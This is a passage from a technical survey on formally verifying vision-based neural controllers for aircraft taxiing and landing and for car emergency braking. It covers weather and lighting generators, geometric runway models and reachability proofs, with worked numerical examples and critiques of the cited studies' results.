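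A more serious problem for taxiing is that the translator might move the runway markings. The objective permits this as long as the translated images, as a group, resemble the real snowy ones. Handling content separately makes such shifts less likely but does not rule them out. A small shift doesn't change the correct answer for a traffic sign classifier, because the sign is still the same sign. But if a centreline moves, the correct cross-track position changes too, and a verifier would compare the network's estimate with the wrong value.

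Robey and colleagues used their translators to train classifiers rather than to verify them. One of their algorithms draws several values of δ for each batch of images and trains the classifier on the draw with the highest loss. Another follows the gradient to a δ with high loss, and a third adds random translations to the training data. None of the three can rule out a worse δ. Accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was up to 30 percentage points higher than with earlier methods. They also chained translators to handle two conditions at once. A verifier could do the same, but it would have to bound each added network.

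Wu and colleagues proved properties over learned fog, using small photographs of everyday objects and the same type of generator as Wong and Kolter. For each of 100 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, they spent up to 20 minutes trying to prove that the classifier would stay correct for every fog image within a given latent radius.

| Condition | Proved at radius 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
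|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Fog was by far the hardest of the three to verify. At the largest radius, verification took an average of 256 seconds per photograph, compared with 18.5 for brightness. Part of the difficulty came from the generator's last layer, which uses an S-shaped curve to keep pixel values within their permitted range. Verifiers enclose this curve between straight lines. Wu and colleagues tightened the lines only where the verifier had found a false counterexample, one that the looser lines allowed but the real curve did not. For one pair of networks, this raised the average fog radius they could prove from 0.273 with branch and bound alone to 0.287.

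The generator scales the radius separately for each photograph, so 0.2 may mean thin fog on one and thicker fog on another, and no radius corresponds to a particular visibility. Wu and colleagues warn that radii are not comparable between images or between generators. They are also not comparable between rows of the table, because a radius of 0.5 in brightness may be a larger or smaller change than 0.5 in fog.

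### Tying a latent variable to a measured quantity

Akinwande and colleagues train their generator, which they call a stochastic world model, so that its latent variable has a unit. For the braking car, that variable is the sun's altitude in degrees. They made 240 runs in the CARLA driving simulator, each with a fixed altitude drawn between 0° and 90°, and saved all 13,056 frames with the car's state and the altitude. They then trained the generator to reproduce each frame from its state and altitude, using a loss that combines pixel differences and structural similarity.

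The state and the sun enter the network in different places. A first layer turns the state into 32 coarse maps of 4×4 values. Three further stages each double the resolution and end with eight maps of 32×32, which a final convolution combines into a colour image. The sun's altitude z acts only on the eight maps and on the image just before the last squeezing function. In both places it changes every value h in a channel to

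(1 + a(z))·h + b(z),

where a and b are straight-line functions of z, learned separately for each channel. Suppose that for a low sun a = −0.4 and b = 0.1 in one of the maps. A value of 0.5 then becomes 0.4, and a value of 0 becomes 0.1, wherever they stand in the map. The sun can dim or brighten a whole map, but it cannot move anything within it.

Training begins with a and b equal to zero for every sun altitude, so the network at first generates an image from the state alone and then learns how lighting changes it. This keeps the obstacle's position tied to the state, which a weather translator does not ensure.

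It also limits how the image can change with the sun's altitude. Two rescalings, each a linear function of z, make every pixel a quadratic function of the altitude before the final squeezing. As the sun climbs, a pixel can darken and brighten again once, but mostly gradually, so a narrow shadow sweeping across grey tarmac would probably come out broad and faint. The generator also has no input for the sun's compass direction, although a sun at 30° in the morning and one at 30° in the afternoon cast shadows on opposite sides. This may not matter much for a small image of a road, but TaxiNet's errors followed the aircraft's moving shadow, and a generator with only an altitude input for the sun could fail to produce the images that caused those errors.

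When a(z) and h are both uncertain, the verifier bounds their product with a McCormick relaxation, which encloses the product between flat planes. If two quantities each range from 0 to 1 and both equal 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the planes allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Splitting the range of altitudes or states brings the planes closer together.

A range of sun altitudes can be interpreted because each training frame was labeled with its own altitude. If a verifier completes a proof for 20° to 60° but fails below 20°, an operator knows that the proof leaves out the hours around sunrise and sunset, and can look up when those are. A range of GAN noise cannot be interpreted this way, because swapping the generator's two noise inputs would leave the overall collection of images unchanged. Nobody can say which conditions Katz and colleagues removed when they narrowed their noise range. Even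 with altitude labels, the accuracy of the images depends on how well the generator reproduces frames it has not seen.

In the braking proofs, the sun's altitude may take a new value at every control step, 20 times a second, so the proofs cover a sun that jumps from the horizon to overhead between two frames. They are harder to complete than proofs for a fixed or slowly moving sun, and a failure might depend on jumps that never happen. But a completed proof also covers the realistic cases.

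Akinwande and colleagues describe no sun or weather input for their taxiing generator, whose training frames are labelled only with the aircraft's state. Visibility would suit this method as well as sun altitude does, since airports measure it. Cloud is harder to use as an input because its type, height and cover all affect the light. X-Plane has six cloud types with no values in between, so a verifier would have to treat each type separately or use a single measurable quantity, such as the share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground.

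### What aircraft studies have proved so far

A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no aircraft study that proves a property over a generator's fog, cloud or time-of-day input. The closest study, *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), uses formal verification to measure how noise, brightness and contrast affect a network that classifies objects on a runway. It reduces the computation needed for verification by using the fact that these changes grow steadily, so a proof for a large change in brightness, for example, also covers every smaller one. However, darkening a noon image does not reproduce dusk, because it does not lengthen the shadows or turn on the runway lights.

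Other aircraft studies vary environmental conditions without a generator. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examines taxiing in X-Plane under six combinations: morning, evening or night, each with a clear or overcast sky. It does not cover the hours between these settings. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) looks for ranges of two environment parameters in which a vision-based landing system stays safe, and computes reachable sets for the simulated aircraft. It runs the actual perception code instead of joining a generator to a network.

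*Bayesian Data Augmentation and Training for Perception DNN in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2024) reports a landing success rate of 70% on clear days and clear nights and 50% on rainy nights. The study scored its models on ten random starting positions per condition. If the final rates also come from ten landings each, the gap is two landings, too few to show that rain made the difference.

| Condition | Encoding | Aircraft or car | Proof or test |
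|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform haze | Formula, one density input | Car: traffic signs (Paterson and colleagues) | Proof |
| Fog that thickens with distance | Scattering formula, β as input | None found | None found |
| Fog | Learned generator, latent radius without units | Neither: everyday objects (Wu and colleagues) | Proof |
| Snow, rain, haze | Translator, eight inputs without units | Car: traffic signs (Robey and colleagues) | Test, after training |
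| Sun altitude, 0° to 90° | Measured latent variable | Car: braking (Akinwande and colleagues) | Proof |
| Brightness, contrast | Changes to existing images | Aircraft: runway objects (*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier*) | Proof |
| Time of day, cloud, rain | Simulator settings, no generator | Aircraft: taxiing (Fremont and colleagues) | Test |
| Time of day, cloud | Generator input | Aircraft: none found | None found |

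Much of what a first proof for taxiing would need already exists. Fremont and colleagues built an interface that sets X-Plane's time and weather from a script, so a team could render new runway frames and save the sun's position and cloud type with each one. Current verifiers can handle the small taxiing network. The generator would still need a way to move shadows, and the verifier would have to handle the extra inputs.

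## How changes of viewpoint are encoded for landing and runway detection

Only rough formulas or trained networks can reproduce the effects of fog, cloud and sunlight on an image. Changes of viewpoint are easier to reproduce because the laws of perspective determine where each point of a known runway appears. The taxiing generator of Katz and colleagues learned this relationship from 10,000 images. For landing, researchers have instead derived it from the camera and the runway's dimensions, or used it to warp existing photographs.

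### Where a runway corner appears

A pinhole camera is an idealised camera with no lens distortion. If it points horizontally along the runway, a point X metres to its right, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at

u = f X / Z, v = f Y / Z,

where u is the number of pixels to the right of the image centre, v the number below it, and f the focal length in pixels. If the camera tilts down by an angle θ, the vertical position becomes v = f tan(α − θ), where α is the point's angle below the horizontal.

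Suppose f is 1,000 and the aircraft is 1 km from a runway 40 m wide and 3 km long, lined up with its centreline and 50 m above the ground. The right-hand corners then appear at these positions:

| Camera | Near corner: right, down | Far corner: right, down |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 20.0, 50.0 | 5.0, 12.5 |
| 1 m higher | 20.0, 51.0 | 5.0, 12.75 |
| Tilted 1° down | 20.0, 32.5 | 5.0, −5.0 |

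One degree of tilt moves the runway's near corner in the image as far as 17.5 m of extra height would, so a network could not distinguish the two from that corner alone. Tilt moves the near and far corners by the same amount, but extra height moves the near corner four times as far as the far one, which stretches the runway in the image. A landing network has to detect this small difference in shape, and a generator used to verify the network has to reproduce it correctly.

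### A runway drawn by fixed weights

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) writes part of this geometry as a ReLU network whose weights are calculated from the camera and the pixel grid instead of trained. The network draws only the two long edges of a runway on a 16×16 binary image, leaving out the centreline, threshold markings, terrain and sky.

Projection requires dividing one input by another, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore leave the projection outside the network. Their network receives the image positions of an edge's two ends, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), and the value ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, so it only has to draw a straight line between two points.

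For each pixel, the network tests whether the runway edge crosses any of the pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. A weighted sum of the inputs gives each end a positive or negative number, depending on its side. Two numbers a and b have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|. If a is 2 and b is −3, then |a + b| is 1 and |a| + |b| is 5, so the signs differ and the ends lie on opposite sides. ReLUs can compute this test because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

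The drawing network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each edge, or 34,816 for both edges at 16×16. The landing controller that takes the image as input has only 256 ReLUs. Doubling the resolution in both directions would quadruple the number of ReLUs in the drawing network.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. Very short edges appear to be an exception. If the camera in the example above had 16 pixels instead of 1,000, with the same angle of view, each runway edge would fit inside a single pixel without crossing any of its sides, so the test would leave that pixel blank.

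The controller takes the image and returns a rate of change of pitch. In the simulation, the aircraft flies at 25 m/s, always points along the runway and acts every 0.1 seconds. Santa Cruz and Shoukry first divided the space of image positions into 4,096 cubes. For each cube, they computed where the aircraft could go if the controller's output differed by up to μ from its value at the cube's centre. Each value of μ they tried took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds, and the largest they accepted was 1.1 radians per second. Finally, they used the verifier PeregriNN to check, one cube at a time, that the controller's output stayed within this limit, which took an average of 76 seconds per cube. They give timings for 100 random cubes and for the first 500. At the average rate, all 4,096 would take about 86 hours.

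They report that the controller is safe, but the requirement was weak. The aircraft had to avoid an unsafe condition 800 m along the runway axis and 200 m up, with a pitch angle of 1 radian (57°), and the check covered only 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. A controller whose output can vary by 1.1 radians per second within one cube passes this test. The result does not show that the aircraft touches down on the runway. The framework can also express a requirement such as landing before the runway ends, but the experiment did not include one.

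The cubes are also hard to interpret because their sides are measured in pixels. For the 16-pixel version of the example camera, a one-pixel shift of the near corner corresponds to a 62.5 m change in height.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that real image formation may not fit a piecewise linear network, that the method cannot include image noise, and that it slows down as the number of pixels grows. The method also cannot handle fog or dusk, because an image with only two brightness values cannot show a faint runway.

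### A pose estimator with a stated error bound

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the drawing method from lines to flat shapes. Its generator takes the six numbers of the camera's pose (three for position and three for orientation) and draws any flat object made of polygons. The generator includes the projection calculation, with its sines and products. A pixel belongs to a polygon if it lies on the same side of every edge, and the generator tests this with the same absolute-value trick. A set of runway threshold markings, including its stripes and identifying characters, takes 19 polygons.

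They use the generator to train a network that estimates the pose from the image. To bound its error, they test it on a grid of poses and extend the result to the poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L_g L_e + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. The Lipschitz constants L_g and L_e limit, respectively, how fast the generated image can change as the camera moves and how fast the estimate can change as the image changes. Between grid points, the true pose differs from the nearest tested pose by at most η, and the estimate differs from the one at that tested pose by at most L_g L_e η. The remaining term, δ, allows for different poses that produce the same image, since no estimator could tell them apart.

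The bound applies when the camera is calibrated, the whole object is in view, and the image differs from the ideal one in a limited number of pixels. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large obstruction or a general change of lighting can change more pixels than this limit allows.

The test used markings scaled down to 0.3 by 0.1 m, at distances of 1.2 to 4 m. The grid contained about 5.8 million poses, spaced 50 mm and 5° apart. The largest position error on the grid was 1,963 mm, so the bound on position error was 1,963 + 50 × (0.3976 + 1) = 2,033 mm. The bound on rotation error was 31.45°.

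These bounds are too wide to be useful. A program that ignored the image and always answered with the centre of the tested region would have a straight-line error of at most about 1,640 mm. The estimator is usually much more accurate than its bounds guarantee, with a median error of 128 mm on 10,000 random poses. The best classical method had a median error of 23 mm but gave a usable answer for only 89% of the poses. For a road sign viewed from closer up, the bound was 434 mm, about half the largest possible error from always answering with the centre.

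The proof also has a gap because it assumes a finite L_g, set to 1 in the calculation, while the generator's pixels are either 0 or 1. As the camera moves, a pixel flips at one exact position, so the image changes by a full unit over an arbitrarily small distance, which no finite L_g allows. The value of δ is doubtful too. The team set it to zero because no two grid poses gave the same image, but they explain elsewhere that poses less than a pixel apart must give the same image. A further check used 500,000 simulated poses drawn from the same grid, so it did not test the poses in between.

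The real images came from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel. The team filmed the small markings among other objects, without using an aircraft, and processed 1,320 frames.

### Warping a photograph

A drawn runway lacks the texture, terrain and shadows of a real one. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, keep these by starting from a photograph and calculating how it would look from a slightly different viewpoint. For a flat scene, the two views are related by a homography, a 3×3 matrix that gives each point's new position:

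H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation and t is its movement. The plane has normal n and lies at distance d from the camera. When a level camera climbs from height h to h + Δh, the formula multiplies every row's distance from the horizon by (h + Δh)/h. In the earlier example, this factor is 51/50, which moves the near corner from 50 to 51 pixels below the horizon and the far corner from 12.5 to 12.75.

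The formula fails for objects that rise above the ground plane. From a height of 50 m, the top of a 60 m control tower 1 km away might appear 10 pixels above the horizon. If the camera climbs 1 m, the top should drop to 9 pixels above the horizon, but the homography raises it to 10.2. Durand and colleagues therefore limit the method to mostly flat scenes and ignore occlusion between objects. If the camera turns without moving, however, t is zero and the formula holds for scenes of any shape.

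Rotation poses a different problem because it brings things into view that the photograph didn't record. Software has to fill in the missing strip at the edge, for example with black or with a reflection of the picture, and the choice can affect the result. On small photographs of everyday objects, with the camera turning sideways by up to 2.5°, the proofs succeeded for 34% of images with black edges and 42% with reflected edges.

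To verify a network, the method treats the camera movement as the input and tracks how each pixel's brightness changes with it. It samples the resulting curve and fits straight lines above and below it. The curve might cross a line between samples, so the method limits how far it can cross by using a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change. For example, suppose a proposed lower line is too high by 0.01 at one end of a 0.1° interval and by 0.02 at the other, and the Lipschitz constant is 0.3 per degree. The line is then too high by at most 0.03 anywhere in the interval, so lowering it by 0.03 makes it valid. The method splits intervals until this limit is tight enough, then passes the lines for all pixels to a verifier called VENUS.

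These steps are sound only if the Lipschitz constant is large enough. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their code, which had left a term out of this constant.

Their aircraft example is a small network that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between continuing an approach and going around. They trained it on LARD, a public collection of landing-approach images, reduced to 32×32 pixels. They labelled a runway visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and absent if it covered less than one, and left out the images in between. On the test images, the network missed 26 of 187 runways and reported a runway in 36 of 469 images without one. They took the images for verification from those it had classified correctly.

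The proofs succeeded for 16% of the images when the camera could move by up to 10 cm, and for 1% when it could rotate by up to 1°. Durand and colleagues don't specify the direction of movement, the axis of rotation or the run time for this network. For everyday photographs of the same size, computing the pixel bounds took an average of 1,859 seconds on a laptop, and verification took another 41 seconds.

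They attribute the low figures to the network, which they had not trained for robustness. But the result for 10 cm is surprising. If the earlier example camera is reduced to 32 pixels, climbing 10 cm moves the near corner by 0.003 of a pixel, which changes the brightness of a pixel at the edge of a bright marking by about 0.001. In their benchmark tests, the team allowed an error of 0.01 when computing each pixel's bounds. If they used the same setting here, the slack in the bounds could be several times larger than the change they were studying, at least for distant runways. Some proofs may then have failed because the bounds included images that no camera movement would produce. The paper gives no example of a movement that changes this network's answer.

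### Rendering a reconstructed scene

A generator needs a three-dimensional model of the scene to handle buildings and hills correctly. Gaussian splatting is one way to build such a model from photographs. It represents the scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. A renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours, giving less weight to blobs that are behind others.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, bound the result of this process over a range of camera positions and angles. They compute a lowest and a highest value for every pixel, and every image the renderer can produce within that range lies between these values. Blending is difficult to bound because the order of the blobs can change as the camera moves. If a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front, a simple calculation gives a highest value of 1 for all three colours, which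 allows a white pixel that no camera position produces. For each pair of blobs, Li and colleagues bound whether one lies in front of the other and use this to limit each blob's contribution separately, which avoids sorting the blobs.

The method handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. It is 2 to 14 times faster than an earlier method, which handled scenes made of triangles and let the camera move but not turn. In Li and colleagues' illustrated example, the camera moves 10 cm past a Lego bulldozer. In a later conference version, also called *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) carry the pixel bounds through neural networks. Their slides describe the task as checking classification and pose estimation without feeding the results back into the camera's movement. Neither version's abstract reports a proof for an aircraft or a runway.

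### What each method assumes

| Method | Assumption about the scene | Changes it cannot express | Proved limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn lines (Santa Cruz and Shoukry) | Two runway edges of known size, nothing else | Texture, lighting, fog, other objects | Exact for the ideal camera, except very short edges; none for a real camera |
| Drawn polygons (Santa Cruz and colleagues) | Flat object of known shape, fully in view | Gradual changes of brightness, large obstructions | Stated for the pose estimate, but the proof has a gap |
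| Warped photograph (Durand and colleagues) | Flat scene, unless the camera only rotates | Objects hiding one another, new scenery at the edges, new weather | Contains every warped image; none for real images of uneven scenes |
| Gaussian splats (Li and colleagues) | The reconstruction matches the real place | Anything missing from the reconstruction | Contains every rendered image; none for the reconstruction itself |

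These methods have an advantage over a trained generator because their errors come from assumptions that an engineer can check one at a time. A surveyor can measure how flat an airfield is, and an engineer can calibrate the camera to measure how far its lens departs from the pinhole model. An engineer can check a GAN only by comparing its images with real ones.

The geometry would also help add fog to a landing proof, since the scattering formula needs the distance to what each pixel shows. On flat ground, a row v pixels below the horizon shows a point f h / v metres ahead of a level camera at height h. In the earlier example, the row 50 pixels below the horizon shows ground 1,000 m ahead when the camera is at 50 m, and 1,200 m ahead when it is at 60 m. With a visibility of 5 km, that increase in height reduces the share of light reaching the camera from the ground in that row from 0.55 to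 0.49. A generator built this way could take both height and visibility as inputs, and a verifier could search for the worst combination of the two.

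## Proving that a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway

Each steering command changes where the camera takes the next image, so a bound on the perception network's error for one image does not show that the aircraft stays on the runway. A proof has to cover every state the aircraft could reach during the whole run, whichever images the generator produces. Katz and colleagues did this for the small taxiing network, and Cai and colleagues later repeated and tightened the calculation.

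### From a range of steering angles to a set of next states

The model used in the repeat updates the cross-track position p and heading error θ every 0.05 seconds:

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the taxi speed of 5 m/s, L is the 5 m between the front and back wheels, and Δt is 0.05 s. The controller computes the steering angle φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ from the network's estimates once a second and holds it for the next 20 updates.

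The analysis covers positions from −11 to 11 m and headings from −30° to 30°. It divides each range into 128 parts, giving 16,384 cells of about 0.17 m by 0.47°. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over all the states in the cell and the whole latent box. In this model, a larger starting heading or steering angle always leads to a larger heading a second later, so the extremes of the next state can be computed from the extremes of the inputs. These extremes bound a rectangle of next states, and every cell that overlaps it counts as a possible next cell.

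The table shows what happens to one cell over one second. Perfect estimates would give steering angles between −1.86° and −1.53° in this cell. Suppose varying the images widens that range to between −2.4° and −1.0°.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-track position at the start | 2.06 m | 2.23 m |
| Heading error at the start | 0° | 0.47° |
| Steering angle (assumed) | −2.4° | −1.0° |
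| Heading error after 1 s | −2.40° | −0.53° |
| Cross-track position after 1 s | 1.96 m | 2.23 m |

The lowest final heading comes from starting at 0° and steering at −2.4°. Because v/L is 1 per second, the heading changes by tan(−2.4°) = −0.0419 radians, or −2.40°. The heading averages about −1.14° during the turn, so the aircraft moves 5 × sin(1.14°), or 0.10 m, towards the centreline. The final rectangle overlaps two columns and five rows of the grid, so this cell has ten possible next cells.

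### Which starting states are safe

Once every cell has its list of next cells, the rest of the proof uses no neural network. The analysis first marks the cells more than 10 m from the centreline, where the aircraft is off the runway. It then marks every cell that can lead to a marked cell, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked cells are the starting states that Katz and colleagues proved safe. From any of them, no sequence of generated images can take the model aircraft off the runway, however long it taxis.

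The marked cells are undecided for two reasons. From some of them, the aircraft would leave the runway. With perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 8 m from the centreline and points 30° outwards drifts to about 10.1 m before it turns back, while one that starts at 7 m turns back at about 9.3 m. States near an edge with an outward heading therefore cannot be proved safe for this controller. Other cells are marked only because the rectangles are too large. A chain of cells may lead off the runway even though no single run follows it, because each step can start from a different state in the cell than the one the previous step reached.

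Katz and colleagues also tested whether the controller brings the aircraft back to the centreline. This time they ran the analysis forwards, from all positions within 10 m of the centreline and all headings within 10° of the runway's direction. They found that the set of cells the aircraft could be in shrinks towards the centre and stops changing after 16 seconds. The set is then invariant, meaning that an aircraft inside it stays there, because every next cell is already in the set. This timing is plausible for the steering law, since with perfect estimates an aircraft that starts 10 m from the centreline and parallel to it is 1.8 m away after 10 seconds and 0.24 m away after 16.

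### Composition and unrolling

Cai and colleagues traced the excess in these sets to two sources. One, which they call one-step error, arises because the analysis treats the state and the steering angle as independent. In the worked example, an aircraft reaches a final heading of −2.40° only if it starts at a heading of 0° and uses the hardest steering for the whole second, which leaves it at most 2.13 m from the centreline. But the rectangle combines that heading with positions up to 2.23 m from the centreline.

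The analysis also rounds the rectangle up to whole cells, which causes what is called multi-step error. The rectangle in the example has an area of about 6.3 cells, but the next step starts from all ten cells. Those cells include states the aircraft could not have reached, and the analysis then adds the states that could follow from them.

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues join the aircraft model to the generator, perception network and steering law and bound the next state directly, a method they call composition. They first added the aircraft model as another network layer and ran α,β-CROWN on the combined network, but this failed because of the tangent of the steering angle. With accurate estimates, the steering angle never exceeds about 21° on this grid, but the verifier's early bounds were loose enough to include 90°, where the tangent is infinite.

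They then used nnenum, a verifier that computes a ReLU network's outputs exactly. It represents them as star sets, which record how each output depends on the original inputs, so a large steering angle remains linked to the states and images that cause it. The method still has to approximate the sine and tangent, so it replaces each with a straight line near the centre of the set and adds the line's largest possible error. For one sample cell, composition reduced the number of possible next cells from 18 to 13.

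To reduce multi-step error, the method unrolls the loop. It copies the generator, perception network and aircraft model once for each second and analyses the copies as one large system. With two copies, it rounds to cells every two seconds instead of every second. It still computes the states after odd-numbered seconds, so it cannot miss an aircraft that leaves the runway between roundings.

| Taxiing result | Original method | Composition, one step | Composition, two steps unrolled |
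|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after 2 s | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final invariant set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Time until the set stops changing | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |
| Stays within 10 m, cells twice as wide and high | Not proved | Not proved | Proved |
| Stays within 10 m, controller trained for less time | Not proved | Proved | Proved |
| Computing time for the whole grid | Not reported | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

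The two variants in the table use smaller sets of starting states. In the variant with larger cells, the aircraft starts within 9 m of the centreline, and the original method and one-step composition both fail at 3 seconds. The less-trained controller steers the aircraft back to the centre more slowly, and with it the original method fails at 15 seconds. The original method therefore worked partly because its controller steered the aircraft back faster than the analysis accumulated excess states.

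Unrolling a second step multiplied the computing time by 77. The exact analysis has to cover many combinations of on and off ReLUs, and each copy of the generator adds two latent variables because the image may vary independently each second. Geng and colleagues' generator returns one image per state, so unrolling with it would add copies of the networks but no new inputs.

The cell counts do not show how close to the centreline the aircraft ends up. A set of 240 cells has the same area as a rectangle extending 1 m to each side and 4.8° in each direction, or one extending 2 m and 2.4°. Only the first would meet Boeing's requirement of staying within 1.5 m.

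Katz and colleagues reported convergence at 16 seconds, but the rerun of their method converged at 22, from the same starting states and on the same grid. Cai and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may come from the time step, which Katz and colleagues do not give, or from the stopping rule. The rerun continues until two successive sets of cells are identical, and a less strict rule could stop several seconds earlier. With perfect estimates, an aircraft that started 10 m from the centerline moves 0.12 m during the sixteenth second, less than the width of a cell. The two-step method may converge later still because it compares sets only every two seconds and has a smaller set to reach. The difference between 16 and 22 seconds does not affect the proof that the aircraft stays on the runway.

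### Why a faster controller is harder to verify

The controller in these proofs acts on one image a second. Raising the control frequency would normally improve steering, but ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that it also shrinks the region an analysis can prove safe.

Rounding to cells causes a large part of the problem. An aircraft that points 5° towards the centreline gets 0.44 m closer in a second, which is more than two cell widths. In 0.05 seconds it gets only 0.02 m closer, an eighth of a cell. If the analysis rounded to whole cells every 0.05 seconds, it would put an aircraft that started at the outer edge of a cell back at that edge after each step, and might never show it getting closer. Smaller cells would help, but halving their size in both dimensions quadruples their number.

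ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead let the steering change continuously. In each cell, they replace the generator and controller with a linear formula for the steering angle plus a margin for its error. The tool CORA then computes where the aircraft can go over a time step. The formula must hold wherever the aircraft may travel during that step, so they simulate sample runs, draw a region around them and enlarge it. They enlarge the region further and fit a new formula if the computed states leave it.

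The researchers describe the region they could verify as promising. However, the proof depends on error margins, which are certain only if a neural network verifier confirms them for the whole region. Some of these checks were difficult for existing verifiers.

### Starting from a bound on the estimates

A proof about a run can also begin with a limit on the network's errors and leave out the images. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this to the same taxiing controller. They assume that each estimate equals the true value plus an error within a fixed range, then compute, for every starting state,

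V = the smallest margin to an unsafe state during the run, under the worst possible errors.

If V is positive, the aircraft stays safe. The method solves a differential equation for V over the state space instead of passing rectangles from cell to cell, so it avoids much of the excess described above. The steering law is simple enough that the method can find the worst error exactly at every state. When the aircraft is not safe, the calculation also produces the sequence of errors that causes the failure.

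The steering law itself shows how accurate the estimates have to be. Suppose the network always overestimates the cross-track position by a and the heading by b degrees. The aircraft settles parallel to the runway where the steering angle is zero:

0.74(p + a) + 0.44b = 0, so p = −(a + 0.59b).

Constant errors of 1 m and 1° leave the aircraft 1.59 m from the centreline, just outside Boeing's limit. Errors that change during the run could push it further away.

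A verified generator could supply the limits on a and b, but Lin and colleagues leave generative models to future work. A single limit for the whole runway would discard useful information, because the network may be accurate near the centreline and poor near the edges. The cell method accounts for this difference by computing a separate steering range for each cell.

*GUARDIAN* (2026) adds a safety filter that can override the controller of a taxiing aircraft, which updates its steering ten times a second. The filter combines a neural network verifier with a reachability calculation. In the paper's example, an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.021 makes the aircraft violate its safety limits when the filter is absent. The result covers only small pixel changes, not scene changes produced by a generative model. Ma and colleagues' 2026 taxiing result uses a generator, but it gives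 a probability of staying safe, based on sampled starting states. For landing, a limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no closed-loop proof with a generator later than Santa Cruz and Shoukry's two-second check, though it may have missed some.

### Emergency braking as a test of scale

The largest closed-loop proofs with image generators are for a simulated car that must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. A perception network estimates the distance to the vehicle from a 32×32 image, and a second network uses this estimate and the car's true speed to set the brakes. The state consists of the distance, from 0 to 60 m, and the speed, from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells.

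The original taxiing method could not prove any cell safe here. Cai and colleagues did better by composing and unrolling, but their results depended strongly on how often the controller acted. The table shows how many cells they proved safe with the grey-image generator. Their own table seems to swap the labels for 5 and 20 updates a second, so the rows here follow the corrected order. Akinwande and colleagues also treat the first row as the result for 20 updates.

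| Updates per second | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Unsafe in simulation | Undecided after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| 5 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |

Rounding probably explains the zero. In the benchmark's model, the car slows by 2.53 m/s each second even when the brake command is zero. At 20 updates a second, it loses 0.13 m/s per step, less than half the 0.3 m/s height of a speed cell. Unless the analysis can prove that the car is braking firmly, it rounds the car's speed back up to its earlier value at every step. Over three unrolled steps, the car loses at least 0.38 m/s, enough to leave the cell.

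Using the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues determined whether each of the 10,000 cells was safe at 20 updates a second. They first simulated 5,000 random samples from each cell and found unsafe runs in 3,464 cells. For the rest, they computed bounds forwards in time, splitting difficult cells into smaller ones and unrolling several steps if necessary. Finally, they tried backward analysis, which works back from the collision to compute a set containing every state that could still lead to one. If the forward bounds at some moment do not overlap this set, the car is safe from then on.

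For example, suppose the forward bounds put the car at least 6 m from the obstacle, moving at no more than 3 m/s. A car at 3 m/s stops within 2 m without braking, so none of these states belongs to the backward set, and the proof can end there. If the forward analysis continued instead, the bounds may widen until they include a collision.

| Analysis that decided the cell | Grey images, GAN | Colour images, world model |
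|---|---|---|
| Simulation (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward bounds (safe) | 2,208 | 305 |
| Optimised bounds and splitting (safe) | 551 | 156 |
| Unrolling (safe) | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis (safe) | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time | 1,043 GPU-hours | 550 GPU-hours |

The first 80% of the grey-image cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% took 880. Akinwande and colleagues compare the total of 1,040 GPU-hours with 374 for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues give the 374 figure for the controller that updates 10 times a second, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

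However, the results for more than half of the proved cells do not depend on the camera. Without braking, the model car stops from speed v in about v²/5.06 metres, or 20 m from 10 m/s. By this calculation, it always stops in time from 3,776 cells, whatever the images show. Another 3,300 or so cells contain states from which even full braking, at 7.93 m/s², cannot stop the car in time. The outcome depends on perception in the remaining 2,900 or so cells.

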